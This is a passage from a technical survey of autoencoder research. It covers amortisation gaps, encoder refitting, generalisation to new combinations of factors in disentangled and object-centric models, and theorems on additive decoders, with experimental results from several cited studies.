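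Much of the improvement came from having more parameters. The original encoder had 20 and the adaptive one had 68. An ordinary encoder with 68 parameters reached −6.84, roughly 70% of the way from −7.83 to the adaptive encoder's average of about −6.40. Matching the adaptive encoder took about 116 parameters, so the adaptive design is more efficient but not the only way to get the result. Cremer and colleagues had similarly found that parameters meant to make the code distribution more flexible mostly improved the encoder's predictions. When they attached very simple encoders to a fixed MNIST decoder, replacing the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution cut the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 nats and the amortisation gap from 43.22 to 12.86 nats.

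On held-out MNIST digits, the adaptive encoder raised the ELBO from −79.42 to −78.68, averaged over ten runs. The gains on Fashion-MNIST and on OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters, were also statistically significant. But the decoder kept training alongside the hypernetwork in these experiments, so the gains cannot be attributed solely to a smaller amortisation gap.

Pollastro and colleagues prove that the best ELBO their encoder can achieve is at least as high as the original encoder's, because h can always output zero. They note that this does not guarantee a better result after training. The proof guarantees even less on new inputs, because the hypernetwork is trained on the same data as the encoder. If no training input lies beyond ±3, there is no more reason to expect h to be right at x = 5 than to expect the encoder to be.

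### When the decoder is wrong too

Refitting and training on model samples both use the decoder as if it were correct. Suppose that in the example the true mean of x is 3z, while the decoder still uses 2z. The true posterior at x = 5 then has mean 1.5. The encoder outputs a code of 1.2, and refitting moves the code to 2.0, the best value for the wrong decoder. The ELBO rises by 1.6 nats, as before, but the code's distance from the correct mean grows from 0.3 to 0.5. An encoder trained on the decoder's samples would learn the same wrong answer.

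A limited encoder can also make the decoder learn the wrong function. Premkumar and Lucioni (2026), in *The Diffusion Encoder*, give an example in which x equals z² plus noise. For a large x, the exact posterior has two peaks, near √x and −√x, which a Gaussian encoder cannot represent. Their decoder was a cubic polynomial and could easily have learned z², but it became almost linear because a linear decoder has a Gaussian posterior. Refitting the code afterwards cannot repair such a decoder.

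Cremer and colleagues found signs of the same adaptation on MNIST. The lower bound given by the best Gaussian for each image fell 1.43 nats short of the log-likelihood in a VAE trained with Gaussian code distributions, and 24.6 nats short in one trained with more flexible distributions. The first decoder had evidently learned posteriors that a Gaussian fits well. This makes them easier for the encoder to approximate, and it isn't necessarily harmful, since the log-likelihoods of the two models differed by less than a nat.

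Premkumar and Lucioni propose removing the restriction by using a diffusion model as the encoder. The encoder produces a code, which a short series of noisy gradient steps moves towards the exact posterior of the current decoder. The encoder then trains to produce the improved codes directly, and the decoder trains to reconstruct images from them. Training was stable on four image datasets but slower than for an ordinary VAE, which also achieved slightly lower reconstruction error at the same measured rate. The measure overstates the diffusion encoder's rate, so the true difference may be smaller. In the z² example, even this encoder learned nearly Gaussian codes, so giving it more freedom did not lead the encoder and decoder to the correct solution.

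### Results under an actual shift

All the held-out results so far come from test images with the same distribution as the training images. Zhang, Hayes and Barber state this assumption explicitly. A remedy for overfitting fills gaps between training examples. It may therefore help with shifted data that stays close to those examples, but it won't necessarily help with a new kind of corruption or a new factor value.

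Xiao and colleagues tested corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C, which contains 19 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, by training four kinds of classifier on the images' codes. On average, the classifiers were more accurate with codes from the VAE trained on synthetic images than with codes from an ordinarily trained VAE, and less accurate with codes from one trained with augmentation. But for each corruption, they trained the classifier on some of the corrupted images' codes and tested it on the rest. The higher accuracy therefore shows that the codes kept more information about the object, but the experiment doesn't establish that a corrupted image gets the same code as its clean original, or how large the amortisation gap was.

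Research outside autoencoders gives some support for refitting when the data shift. *Reliable amortized variational inference with physics-based latent distribution correction* (2022) studies a network that infers images from physical measurements. After training, the measurements changed to have two to four times fewer signal sources and 1.5 to 3 times stronger noise. The network's uncorrected estimates became unreliable, and adjusting its latent distribution to the new data corrected the errors. The method uses the physics of the measurement in place of a learned decoder. An image autoencoder has no such independent standard, so the result is only indirect evidence that refitting would help one.

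In a small synthetic test, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) adds a layer of 256 units to the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. This closed the amortisation gap on data like the training data, where the codes became almost perfect, but it did not help with a combination of latent variables that was absent from training. The codes for that combination were completely wrong because the encoder assigned every point to one of the familiar combinations. Per-sample sparse coding avoids relying on the encoder's prediction by solving for each input's code separately.

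## New combinations and new values of familiar factors

Suppose a model has trained on red balls and blue cubes and then receives a red cube. The colour and the shape are familiar, and only the combination is new. If one coordinate of the latent code tracks colour and another tracks shape, encoding a red cube requires only values that each coordinate already took in training. Researchers therefore hoped that disentangled representations like this would make new combinations easy to handle. Models could then train on far fewer combinations, which matters because six factors with ten values each have only 60 values in total but form a million combinations. Tonnaer notes in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations* that covering every combination soon becomes unmanageable in realistic settings.

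Early results seemed to show that models could produce new combinations of familiar factors. One model generated a room with a white suitcase, blue walls and a magenta floor, although its training images included no such room. But Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, point out that it is unclear exactly which combinations were missing from that model's training set. In their study, they systematically varied which combinations were left out.

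### Withholding one combination or a whole range

The main dataset was dSprites, a set of black-and-white images of squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. For the easiest test, Montero and colleagues divided each of these five factors into three bins, giving 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and excluded one of them from training, ellipses of certain sizes and rotations in one corner. For a harder test, the excluded combination involved only two factors, shape and horizontal position. The training set had no squares in the right half of the image, but it had squares on the left and other shapes on the right. For the hardest test, extrapolation, the training set had no shapes in the right half.

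The models were ordinary VAEs, VAEs with β = 8 or 12, and FactorVAEs, which penalise statistical dependence between the coordinates of the code. All of them could reconstruct the single missing combination, but none could reconstruct squares on the right or any shape beyond the cutoff. Results on 3D Shapes, the dataset of rendered rooms, followed the same pattern.

More disentangled models did no better, but their errors were different. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place. The more disentangled ones drew a clear shape, the one with the most similar pixels among those that had appeared there in training, so a square might come out as an ellipse.

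Training only on reconstruction may do little to make a model learn how factors combine. Montero and colleagues therefore added a task in which the model received two images and an instruction, such as to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. The model learned the task and developed highly disentangled codes, but it still failed the harder tests. Its average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) rose from 50 on training images to 346 on the withheld range, and from 32 to 19,139 under extrapolation. For the single missing combination, it fell from 37 to 14, perhaps because those images were easy to draw.

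### Errors in both halves of the model

A wrong shape can come from the encoder or the decoder. To test the decoder alone, the 2021 study removed the encoder and supplied the true factor values as the code. The decoder then had a better likelihood than the complete models, but it still could not generate the withheld combinations.

*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examined the encoder. It used the two-image task to obtain codes in which nearly every factor had its own coordinate, then checked where the encoder placed withheld images. These were squares on the right in dSprites, pill-shaped objects in blue to purple colours in 3D Shapes, and cylinders in half of the vertical range in MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robot arm. The reconstructions usually had the right position or colour but the wrong shape. The codes were also wrong. On dSprites and 3D Shapes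 they were displaced so far that they overlapped the codes of training images, while on MPI3D they were displaced less but were more scattered.

Montero and colleagues tested the encoder separately by training a complete model on all combinations, freezing its decoder, and retraining the encoder without the withheld combinations. The decoder had already learned to draw every combination, so any new failure had to come from the encoder. The model again failed to reconstruct the withheld combinations. Encoders trained with labels to output the factor values directly also failed.

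The encoder or the decoder can therefore fail even when the other works correctly. In the striped-elephant example of the first section, the encoder was correct but the decoder drew a grey elephant. These experiments suggest that the encoder would often map the image to the wrong point in the latent space as well.

### Composition, interpolation and extrapolation

The failures could still be a weakness of a few kinds of VAE. Schott and colleagues compared 17 approaches and trained more than 2,000 models. The approaches included VAEs with a readout network and networks trained on labels to predict the factors, including large ones pretrained on photographs. The table compares their R² scores for recovering the factors with their scores on a random split.

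| Dataset | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | Largely successful | Largely successful | Large drop |
| CelebGlow (generated faces) | Slight drop | Slight drop | Clear failure |
| MPI3D (real photographs) | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop |
| dSprites | Drop | Drop | Drop |

The dSprites scores also fluctuated because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no readout can recover its rotation. The scores still dropped on a version of the dataset without this ambiguity.

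Schott and colleagues suggest that 3D Shapes is easier because the floor, walls and object stay in roughly the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. On MPI3D, it has to find the tip of the robot's finger before it can read the colour there.

When only one factor was outside its training values, the models still recovered the others almost as well as on a random split, though less consistently. A model can therefore predict the wrong size for an unusually large heart and still predict its position correctly.

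The models did not continue the trend of the factor that was out of range. Schott and colleagues measured how far each prediction lay from the factor's training mean, divided by how far the true value lay from it:

r = |prediction − mean| / |true value − mean|

For the supervised models, nearly all values of r were between 0 and 1. Suppose sizes in training run from 1 to 4, with a mean of 2.5. If a model assigns a size of 3.9 to an object of size 6, r = 1.4 / 3.5 = 0.4. This ratio alone does not prove a pull towards the mean, because a model that always answered 4, the edge of the familiar range, would score 0.43. But on three of the four datasets, predictions for the unfamiliar values also had a correlation of −0.48 or lower with the true values. Predictions tended to move back towards the mean as the true values moved further out, which a constant answer at the edge would not explain.

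### Classifying withheld combinations

Mahon and colleagues argue that reconstructions provide too little information about the code. They ran the classification test described earlier, leaving certain combinations of shape and size out of the training data for both the autoencoder and the classifier, a small neural network. They adjusted each accuracy a to max(0, (a − r)/(1 − r)), where r is the accuracy of chance guessing, so 0 means no better than chance. The table gives the adjusted accuracy in per cent for two of their models. The β-TCVAE penalises dependence between coordinates, as FactorVAE does.

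| Dataset and factor | β-VAE, withheld | β-VAE, random split | β-TCVAE, withheld | β-TCVAE, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, shape | 0.0 | 82.4 | 0.0 | 82.3 |
| dSprites, size | 61.6 | 66.2 | 49.6 | 66.2 |
| 3D Shapes, shape | 33.0 | 96.3 | 29.4 | 96.5 |
| 3D Shapes, size | 67.7 | 96.9 | 77.5 | 96.8 |
| MPI3D, shape | 89.0 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| MPI3D, size | 3.7 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 72.9 |

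On dSprites and MPI3D, one factor stayed mostly readable and the other fell to about chance. Models rarely got both right. The best adjusted score for the pair among seven models was 0.9% on dSprites, 2.3% on MPI3D and 30.3% on 3D Shapes. A fully supervised model scored 0 on all three.

(The published random-split scores for the pair are not a usable baseline. On dSprites, the β-VAE's is 89.4%, well above its 66.2% for size alone, which is impossible if both answers have to be right. The figure matches the model's average accuracy over all factors.)

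MPI3D has only two object sizes, so removing one combination leaves a shape with a single size throughout training. A classifier can then infer the size from the shape, which probably explains why the size score collapsed while the shape score hardly changed. If so, the downstream classifier caused part of the failure. Mahon and colleagues argue against this because a linear classifier, which they believe could not learn such a rule, did even worse. But linear classifiers also did worse on random splits, so this result does not rule out the classifier as a cause. For the β-VAE on dSprites, average accuracy over all factors on those splits was 46% with a linear classifier and 89% with the small network.

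Results differ on whether more disentangled codes help. Montero and colleagues found no relation in 2021. Schott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between disentanglement and the readout's R², although it varied by dataset. Mahon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 with their own metric, which measures how well a single matched coordinate predicts each factor, and 0.46 with Schott and colleagues' metric. Accuracy was near chance on two of their three datasets, so the correlation depends mostly on differences between models on 3D Shapes. Even with a high correlation, the most disentangled model can perform better than the others and still get most answers wrong.

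### Codes that follow the symmetries of the data

Linear symmetry-based disentanglement (LSBD) gives each factor its own part of the code, which can be a circle for a factor such as rotation. It also requires equivariance, which means that a change in a factor produces a corresponding change in the code. When an arrow turns by 30°, for instance, its code moves 30° around the circle. If this rule held for all inputs, the code for a new combination would follow from the codes of familiar ones.

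Tonnaer compared a model built on this principle, LSBD-VAE, with several traditional VAEs while withholding increasingly large regions of factor combinations from training. The ELBO on the withheld images got worse as the region grew. LSBD-VAE outperformed the traditional VAEs on only one of four datasets, Square. It mostly did worse than them even on images of coloured arrows that vary in orientation and hue, although both factors are circular and should suit it.

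The models made different kinds of errors, which the score does not show. At the fifth of seven region sizes, a traditional model, DIP-VAE, turned unfamiliar arrows into dark, unevenly coloured images with roughly the right orientation and hue. LSBD-VAE produced clearer images of the wrong arrow, with a combination of orientation and hue from the training set. DIP-VAE's images had lower pixel error, so they tended to get a better ELBO.

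Tonnaer found that, with enough combinations in training, LSBD-VAE's encoder gave new combinations codes that satisfied equivariance quite well, even where the decoder could not reconstruct them. Montero and colleagues had found misplaced codes, but this may be because their withheld combinations involved shape, and no rotation-like rule turns a square into an ellipse.

### Sensible codes from correlated data

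The most favourable evidence comes from models that were not fully disentangled. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models on data in which pairs of factors were correlated. In one version of 3D Shapes, the object's size c₁ rose with the camera angle c₂. The probability of a combination was proportional to

exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² )

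where α matches the two scales and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. At the strongest setting, σ = 0.2 of the range, large objects at small camera angles had practically zero probability.

Träuble and colleagues examined the model with the best disentanglement score out of 180. Two coordinates of its code both mixed size and angle, with one following the main line of the correlation between them and the other crossing it. The model still reconstructed six combinations of size and angle that were absent from training. In a plot of the two coordinates, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a grid, and the codes of the new combinations extended this grid beyond the training data. A model can therefore place a new combination sensibly without encoding size and angle in separate coordinates.

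They also prove, under smoothness assumptions, that a VAE with independent prior coordinates cannot be disentangled if it matches correlated data exactly. A disentangled model would sometimes generate large objects at small angles, because size and angle would be independent in its prior, but the training data contain no such objects.

The evidence on new combinations is mostly visual and comes mainly from one carefully chosen model, with similar plots for some others. The test was also easier in one respect than removing a block of combinations, because the training data thinned out gradually towards the missing corner. Under the formula, a size half the range away from the one the angle predicts still occurs 4% as often as the predicted size.

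### Which combinations are missing

The size of the withheld region explains part of the disagreement. The table lists tests from the two studies by Montero and colleagues, with the approximate share withheld in each, calculated from the number of values of each factor.

| Withheld combination | Share of all images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of 243 combinations of five factors | 0.4% | Correct |
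| Squares in the middle, with triangles still there | 5% | Wrong code and image |
| Warm floor colours with cold wall colours | 6% | Correct |
| Circles in the middle, with no other shape in the dataset | 9% | Correct code |
| Two object shapes with one background colour | at least 11% | Correct |
| Squares in the right half | 17% | Correct position, wrong shape |

Autoencoders handled the smallest gap in the dSprites training data easily, but not the largest. For a missing ellipse in the first row, the training data includes close neighbours, such as the same ellipse slightly further left. For a square at the right edge, it includes no nearby squares, but it does include an ellipse in the same place that shares many of the square's pixels. The checkerboard split described earlier avoids such wide gaps.

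The size of the gap cannot be the whole explanation, since removing 5% of the images caused a failure while removing 6%, 9% or 11% did not. Its position does not fully explain the failure either. Circles and squares were missing from the same central area, surrounded by training examples, but the failure arose with squares when triangles could take their place.

Montero and colleagues propose that success on new combinations depends mainly on whether the two factors affect the same pixels. Floor colour and wall colour affect separate parts of the image, so a network can learn each independently and get every combination right. Shape and position together determine which pixels are white, so the network has to learn how they interact. Results from two alternative models support this view. A model with separate discrete coordinates, which should suit a factor like shape, still failed on shape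 and position. Another model, which represents factors as transformations, succeeded on floor and wall colours but failed when the missing combination involved shape and object colour.

The proposal also fits the results of Schott and colleagues. They never withheld combinations by shape, yet scores fell sharply on MPI3D, where a network has to locate the object before it can determine its colour. The correlated-factor study fits the proposal less well, because size and camera angle both change the object's outline. But camera angle also changes the view of the walls, so a network can presumably infer the angle from the background.

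*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) still describes disentangled models' ability to handle new combinations as extremely limited. It instead studies object-centric models, which represent each object separately.

### A perfect code and a failing decoder

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, examined a decoder's internal workings to find out why it can fail on new combinations of factors even when its input code separates those factors perfectly. The decoder received horizontal and vertical positions, x and y, through separate input units and was trained to draw one soft dot at that point in an N × N image. The training set included every value of x and every value of y but left out all dots in a central square or in a corner.

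The decoder failed in the missing region with every tested encoding of x and y, typically drawing several dots instead of one. For a new pair (x, y), the output was close to a sum of training images that shared either its x or its y. The decoder had evidently stored whole images and was blending them.

Liang and colleagues followed the two factors through the layers by measuring how a layer's activity changes when x or y changes slightly. If g_xx and g_yy are the squared lengths of the two changes and g_xy is their inner product, the factorisation score is

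1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy)

A score of 1 means that x and y change the layer's activations in perpendicular directions. The score fell with depth, so later layers mixed x and y, which were separate in the input.

Two remedies worked, and both made the network draw each factor separately before combining them. A dot is the product of a vertical stripe at x and a horizontal stripe at y:

dot(u, v) = exp( −(u − x)² / 2s² ) · exp( −(v − y)² / 2s² )

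where u and v are pixel coordinates and s is the dot's width. Adding the stripes gives a cross with a brightness of about 1 along its arms and 2 where they meet. If a later layer subtracts 1 and sets negative values to zero, only the dot remains. A purely additive decoder, of the kind in the next section, would have to stop at the cross.

The first remedy changed the architecture to give each value of x and each value of y its own N × N picture inside the network. It also added two penalties to the loss, which pushed these pictures towards a few simple, even patterns. The pictures developed stripe-like bands, and the network could then draw dots in the missing region. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on missing ones.

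For the second remedy, Liang and colleagues changed only the training data, adding 2N images of single stripes, one for each value of x and one for each value of y. A network trained only on stripes drew crossed stripes at new positions. When the training data also included a modest number of dots from outside the missing corner, the network drew proper dots inside the corner. The number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to N, the width of the image, compared with roughly N³ for dots alone.

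The decoder received perfect codes, so the experiment does not show how to correct encoder errors. Liang and colleagues also do not claim that their methods work for every kind of interaction between factors. Position is especially convenient because a stripe can show a horizontal position without specifying a vertical one. Drawing a shape without a position, or a smile without a face, is much harder.

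## Conditions that guarantee generalisation to new combinations

A decoder that receives the right code for a new combination can still draw the wrong image, because the training images alone don't determine what that combination looks like. A restriction on the decoder can settle the question, and the simplest one is additivity. Suppose a decoder turns two factor values, a and b, into a single number, and we require that

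f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b)

If f(a, b) is additive and training gives f(0, 0) = 2, f(1, 0) = 5 and f(0, 1) = 3, then f(1, 1) must be 6. Changing a from 0 to 1 adds 3 when b is 0, so it must also add 3 when b is 1. If each of the three fitted values is wrong by at most 0.1, the fourth is wrong by at most 0.3.

An encoder works in the other direction. It receives 2, 5 or 3 and must return (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The lowest-degree polynomials that do this are

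a(x) = (x − 2)(x − 3)/6 and b(x) = −(x − 2)(x − 5)/2

and they encode 6 as (2, −2) instead of (1, 1). Adding c(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 5) to either polynomial leaves the three training answers unchanged but moves the answer at 6 by 12c. By choosing c, we can make the encoder return any code for the fourth case while it still fits the first three perfectly.

### The theorem of Wiedemer and colleagues

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, extend this idea to images of several objects. They divide the code into slots, one group of coordinates for each object. An additive decoder draws a separate picture from each slot and adds the pictures:

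D(z) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + φ_K(z_K)

In plain terms, suppose that no two objects share a pixel, and that training includes every object in every state but not every pairing of states. If the decoder is additive and the encoder correctly inverts it on recombined codes, the autoencoder will handle all pairings, including new ones. The full theorem makes these assumptions:

| Applies to | Assumption |
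|---|---|
| Data | The image is a smooth, invertible function of the objects' states |
| Data | At any moment, each pixel responds to at most one object |
| Data | However we divide an object's pixels into two groups, the groups share information about its state |
| Training support | Every state of every object occurs in some training image |
| Training support | The support is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points |
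| Decoder | It is additive, and on training codes each pixel responds to at most one slot |
| Training | The reconstruction loss and the consistency loss (explained below) are both exactly zero |

Each slot then represents the state of exactly one object, up to an invertible change of coordinates, and the reconstruction is exact for every combination. The proof first shows that the slots represent separate objects on the training data. Because the decoder is additive, it also renders new combinations correctly, and the consistency loss makes the encoder invert the decoder on those combinations. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) independently gives a similar guarantee for the decoder, but not for the encoder.

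An object's state combines its shape, position, size and colour, so the theorem covers new combinations of objects but not new combinations of factors within one object. A square in the right half of the image, which the models in the previous section failed on, is a new state of a single object, and the theorem assumes that training included that state.

Convexity is also a strong requirement. If we remove a rectangular block of combinations from the middle or a corner of the range, the rest is no longer convex. The dots that Liang and colleagues withheld from their decoder formed gaps of this kind. The theorem gives no guarantee in such cases, though a model may still generalise.

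As published, the theorem also covers training sets in which one object's state completely determines the other's, so that the support is only a line, but the guarantee fails there. Suppose one lamp lights pixels 1 and 2 with brightness a, and another lights pixels 3 and 4 with brightness b, so the image is (a, a, b, b). In training, a always equals b. Suppose also that the encoder reads a from pixel 1 and b from pixel 3, and the decoder outputs (a, b, b, a). This decoder is additive, both losses are zero, and all the other assumptions hold. But when only the first lamp is on, the autoencoder reconstructs the image (1, 1, 0, 0) as (1, 0, 0, 1).

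The published proof requires varying one object's state while holding the other fixed, which is impossible when the training states lie on a line. If the training set also includes images in which the two lamps differ slightly, the reconstruction loss rules out the faulty decoder. The training data must therefore cover a band around the line, as it did in Wiedemer and colleagues' experiments.

### Compositional consistency

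Reconstruction training makes the encoder invert the decoder only on training images. Compositional consistency extends this to new combinations in five steps:

1. Encode two training images.
2. Build a new code z′ by taking each slot at random from one of the two codes.
3. Decode z′ into an image.
4. Encode that image again.
5. Penalise the squared difference between the result and z′.

The loss is the average of ||E(D(z′)) − z′||². The encoder may return the slots in a different order, so an algorithm first matches them to the slots in z′.

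In the opening example, recombining (1, 0) with (0, 1) can give (1, 1), which the decoder turns into 6. Given 6, the polynomial encoder returns (2, −2), so the penalty is 1² + 3² = 10. The penalty is zero only if the encoder returns (1, 1). Additivity fixes the decoder's output for this fourth case, and the consistency loss trains the encoder to map that output back to (1, 1).

As with other methods that train an encoder on a model's own samples, the decoder's mistakes carry over to the encoder. Recombination can also produce impossible scenes, such as an image with two backgrounds.

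### Tests with two objects

Wiedemer and colleagues generated 64 × 64 images of two objects on a black background. Each object was a triangle or a square with its own position, size and colour. The training images paired objects with similar properties, except for a horizontal offset that separated them, and the test images paired dissimilar ones. The 100,000 training images came from a strip of the factor space that contains roughly 0.5% of all pairings. The strip was not strictly convex, since a shape cannot lie halfway between a triangle and a square, so the experiment went slightly beyond the cases the theorem covers.

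To test the decoder alone, they chose two familiar images, each containing one object from a new pair, and decoded the slots for those two objects together. An additive decoder drew the new pairs well, but the complete autoencoder did so only after the consistency loss had also trained its encoder.

They then modified Slot Attention, a model in which slots compete to represent parts of the image. The table gives R² scores on new pairings. On familiar pairings, every version scored 0.99 on both measures.

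| Version | Recovery of object states | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Both, with a fixed starting point for the slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Additivity alone corrected the decoder but barely changed the scores, because the encoder still gave new pairings the wrong codes. Slot Attention normally starts its slots from random values, which makes it hard for the encoder to return a given code reliably. Using fixed starting values produced the largest gain in reconstruction.

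The table doesn't include a model trained with the consistency loss but without an additive decoder, so it doesn't show how much of the later gains depended on additivity. Wiedemer and colleagues also inspected the training runs by eye and kept only those that had separated the objects in familiar images, so the scores measure how well successful models generalise but not how often training succeeds.

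### Occlusion and other interactions

Wiedemer and colleagues excluded images with overlapping objects because an additive decoder gives the wrong pixel values where one object hides another. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0 on the background, 0.5 when the farther object covers it, and 0.8 when the nearer object does. Where both objects cover the pixel, the decoder predicts 1.3, but the correct value is 0.8.

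Many object-centric models handle occlusion with masks. For each slot, the decoder outputs a picture and a mask, and the model scales the masks so that they add up to 1 at every pixel. This lets one object hide another, but it also makes each slot's contribution depend on all the others, so the decoder is no longer additive. The standard Slot Attention decoder uses such masks, and it failed on new pairings even though no objects overlapped in the data.

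Shadows cause a different error. If a shadow halves the brightness of a floor from 0.4 to 0.2, an additive decoder learns to subtract 0.2. On a floor of brightness 0.8 it then predicts 0.6 instead of 0.4. A product term can represent this:

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + c·ab

Here b is the floor's brightness, a is 1 in full shadow and 0 outside it, and c is −0.5. The three cases from the opening example would not determine f(1, 1) in this larger class, because c is unknown. But if the training support contains even a small rectangle of values, we can compute

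c = [ f(a₂, b₂) − f(a₂, b₁) − f(a₁, b₂) + f(a₁, b₁) ] / [ (a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁) ]

from its corners, and the same c applies everywhere.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, prove that generalisation to new combinations is possible for a class of decoders that includes such products. They assume that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. The proofs cover objects that affect separate pixels, objects whose effects add, and objects with one further order of interaction. They conjecture that the same approach works for higher orders. Occlusion remains difficult because a hidden object may leave no trace in the image, and then no encoder can recover its state.

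### Why encoders are harder to constrain

The restriction works on a decoder, but *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, December 2025) argued that it is generally infeasible to put a similar restriction on an encoder and do without the decoder. The 2026 version, published at the machine learning conference ICML under the more cautious title *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, concludes that using a decoder may be substantially easier.

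They call a method generative if it finds the code of a new image by inverting a learned decoder, and non-generative if it relies on an encoder that was not trained to find codes for such images. By this definition, an ordinary autoencoder is non-generative on new combinations, even though it contains a decoder.

For any dataset, the rule for an additive decoder is that the effect of a must not depend on b. The rule for the encoder, however, changes with the data. In the opening example, the encoder has to map 6 to (1, 1). If f(0, 1) were 4 instead of 3, it would have to map 7 to (1, 1). To state the encoder's rule, we first need to know what the new combination looks like, which the decoder predicts.

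The paper's main theorem applies this to images. Suppose an image consists of p numbers and depends on q hidden factors, with p ≥ q³. A 64 × 64 colour image with ten factors qualifies, because p is 12,288 and q³ is 1,000. Under this condition, for any second derivatives and almost any first derivatives at one image, some encoder with exactly those derivatives inverts some additive generator. A penalty on the encoder's first and second derivatives at single points therefore cannot distinguish good encoders from bad ones.

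A constraint still applies along the surface of valid images, but imposing it on new combinations would require knowing the shape of that surface where there are no training images.

Building the constraint into the architecture is also difficult, because the sum of two encoders that invert additive generators may not invert any generator. For example, the encoder (x₁ − x₂², x₂) inverts the additive generator (a + b², b), and (−x₁ − x₂², −x₂) inverts (−a − b², −b), but their sum, (−2x₂², 0), doesn't invert any generator. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues prove that if a class of encoders contains the inverses of all additive generators and the sum of any two of its members, it can approximate every continuous function, so it imposes no useful restriction. The proof assumes that an image has only as many numbers as there are factors, though a weaker version covers larger images. Adding two linear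 readouts of the same fixed features gives another such readout, but adding two finite neural networks of a fixed size generally doesn't give a network of that size, so the argument doesn't rule out a suitable encoder architecture.

The one exception is when every pixel depends on only one object. The inverse then has a simpler structure that an encoder could in principle follow, and ordinary encoders may generalise well.

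### Tests on rendered animals

To see whether this difference matters in practice, the researchers used 43,520 realistic computer-generated images, each with two animals on a background. There were 32 kinds of animal, ten backgrounds and five textures. They withheld combinations from training in three ways and trained encoders from scratch, either with labels or as part of a VAE. They then used a linear readout to identify both animals and the background, and counted an answer as correct only if all three were right. Accuracy on familiar combinations was at least 99.8%. The table shows accuracy on the withheld combinations.

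| New combination | Images withheld | Slot Attention with labels | Transformer with labels | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 32,000 | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 16,000 | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Two animals | 21,760 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

The animals never hid each other, so the high scores in the last row fit the exception for objects that affect separate pixels. On new backgrounds, the two encoders trained with labels did no better than guessing, which would get a few of the 32,000 images right. Their codes may still have contained useful information, because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. These encoders may also have learned which animals go with which backgrounds and ruled out every new pairing.

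The researchers then used the VAE's decoder in two ways, called replay and search. Replay freezes the decoder and trains the encoder on recombined codes, as compositional consistency does. Search refits the code for each test image. On new backgrounds, replay raised the VAE's accuracy from 7.9% to 83.4%, and search raised it further.

Replay was impossible for new textures because an animal and its texture share a slot, so shuffling slots cannot give an elephant a new texture. Search still improved the results, but it included a term that favoured codes with high-confidence readouts, so the decoder may not account for all of the improvement.

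More data also helped encoders that did not use a decoder. The researchers replaced the first part of the encoder with networks pretrained on other images. On new backgrounds, networks pretrained on ImageNet did better than those trained from scratch, and networks such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which were pretrained on much larger collections, did better still. The trend was similar but weaker for textures. These networks also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the amount of data. Large photo collections may also contain some of the supposedly new combinations, such as an elephant in a desert.

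Replay took about 43 minutes of training (15,000 steps of about 170 milliseconds each), after which the encoder needs only a single pass per image. Search has to be repeated for every new image and took roughly five seconds per image (750 steps of about 215 milliseconds each for a batch of 32 images).

### How far the conclusion reaches

The theory shows that the right restriction is easier to impose on a decoder, but the restriction explains only a small part of the gain in these tests. Replacing the decoder with a more flexible one that did not penalise interactions between slots reduced accuracy on new backgrounds after replay only from 83.4% to 78.5%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from training the encoder on recombined images and from whatever tendencies the flexible decoder already had.

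Dividing the code into slots seems to matter more. Before search, a convolutional autoencoder with a single undivided code was about as accurate on new backgrounds as the slot-based model, but search improved its accuracy much less. The two models also used different types of network, so slots may not explain the whole difference.

A decoder without suitable structure can fail as badly as an encoder, as the decoders in the previous section did even when given perfect codes. Inverting such a decoder would give the wrong code or none at all. Decoders therefore have an advantage only when we know a structure that the data have, and nobody has a rule as simple as addition for combining the shape and position of a single object.

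The proofs also assume that the generator is invertible and that objects interact only through sums and limited products. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that strong occlusion, complex shadows and reflections can violate these assumptions. In other kinds of data, the encoder might even be easier to constrain than the decoder. The researchers did not test photographs, because a rigorous split requires knowing every factor in every image, and no complete list of factors exists for ordinary photographs.

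## Small input changes that move the latent code far

The last two sections covered test images that differed visibly from anything in the training set. An encoder can also fail on an image that is almost identical to a training image, such as one rotated by two degrees, shifted by one pixel, or altered by noise too faint to see. How badly it fails depends largely on how far the latent code moves for a given change in the input.

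### Sensitivity and the encoder's Jacobian

For a small change δ in the input,

E(x + δ) ≈ E(x) + Jδ

where J is now the Jacobian of the encoder alone, not that of the round trip that revealed attractors. The largest factor by which J can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, s₁. A change of length ε therefore moves the code by at most about s₁ε, and it moves it that far only in one particular direction.

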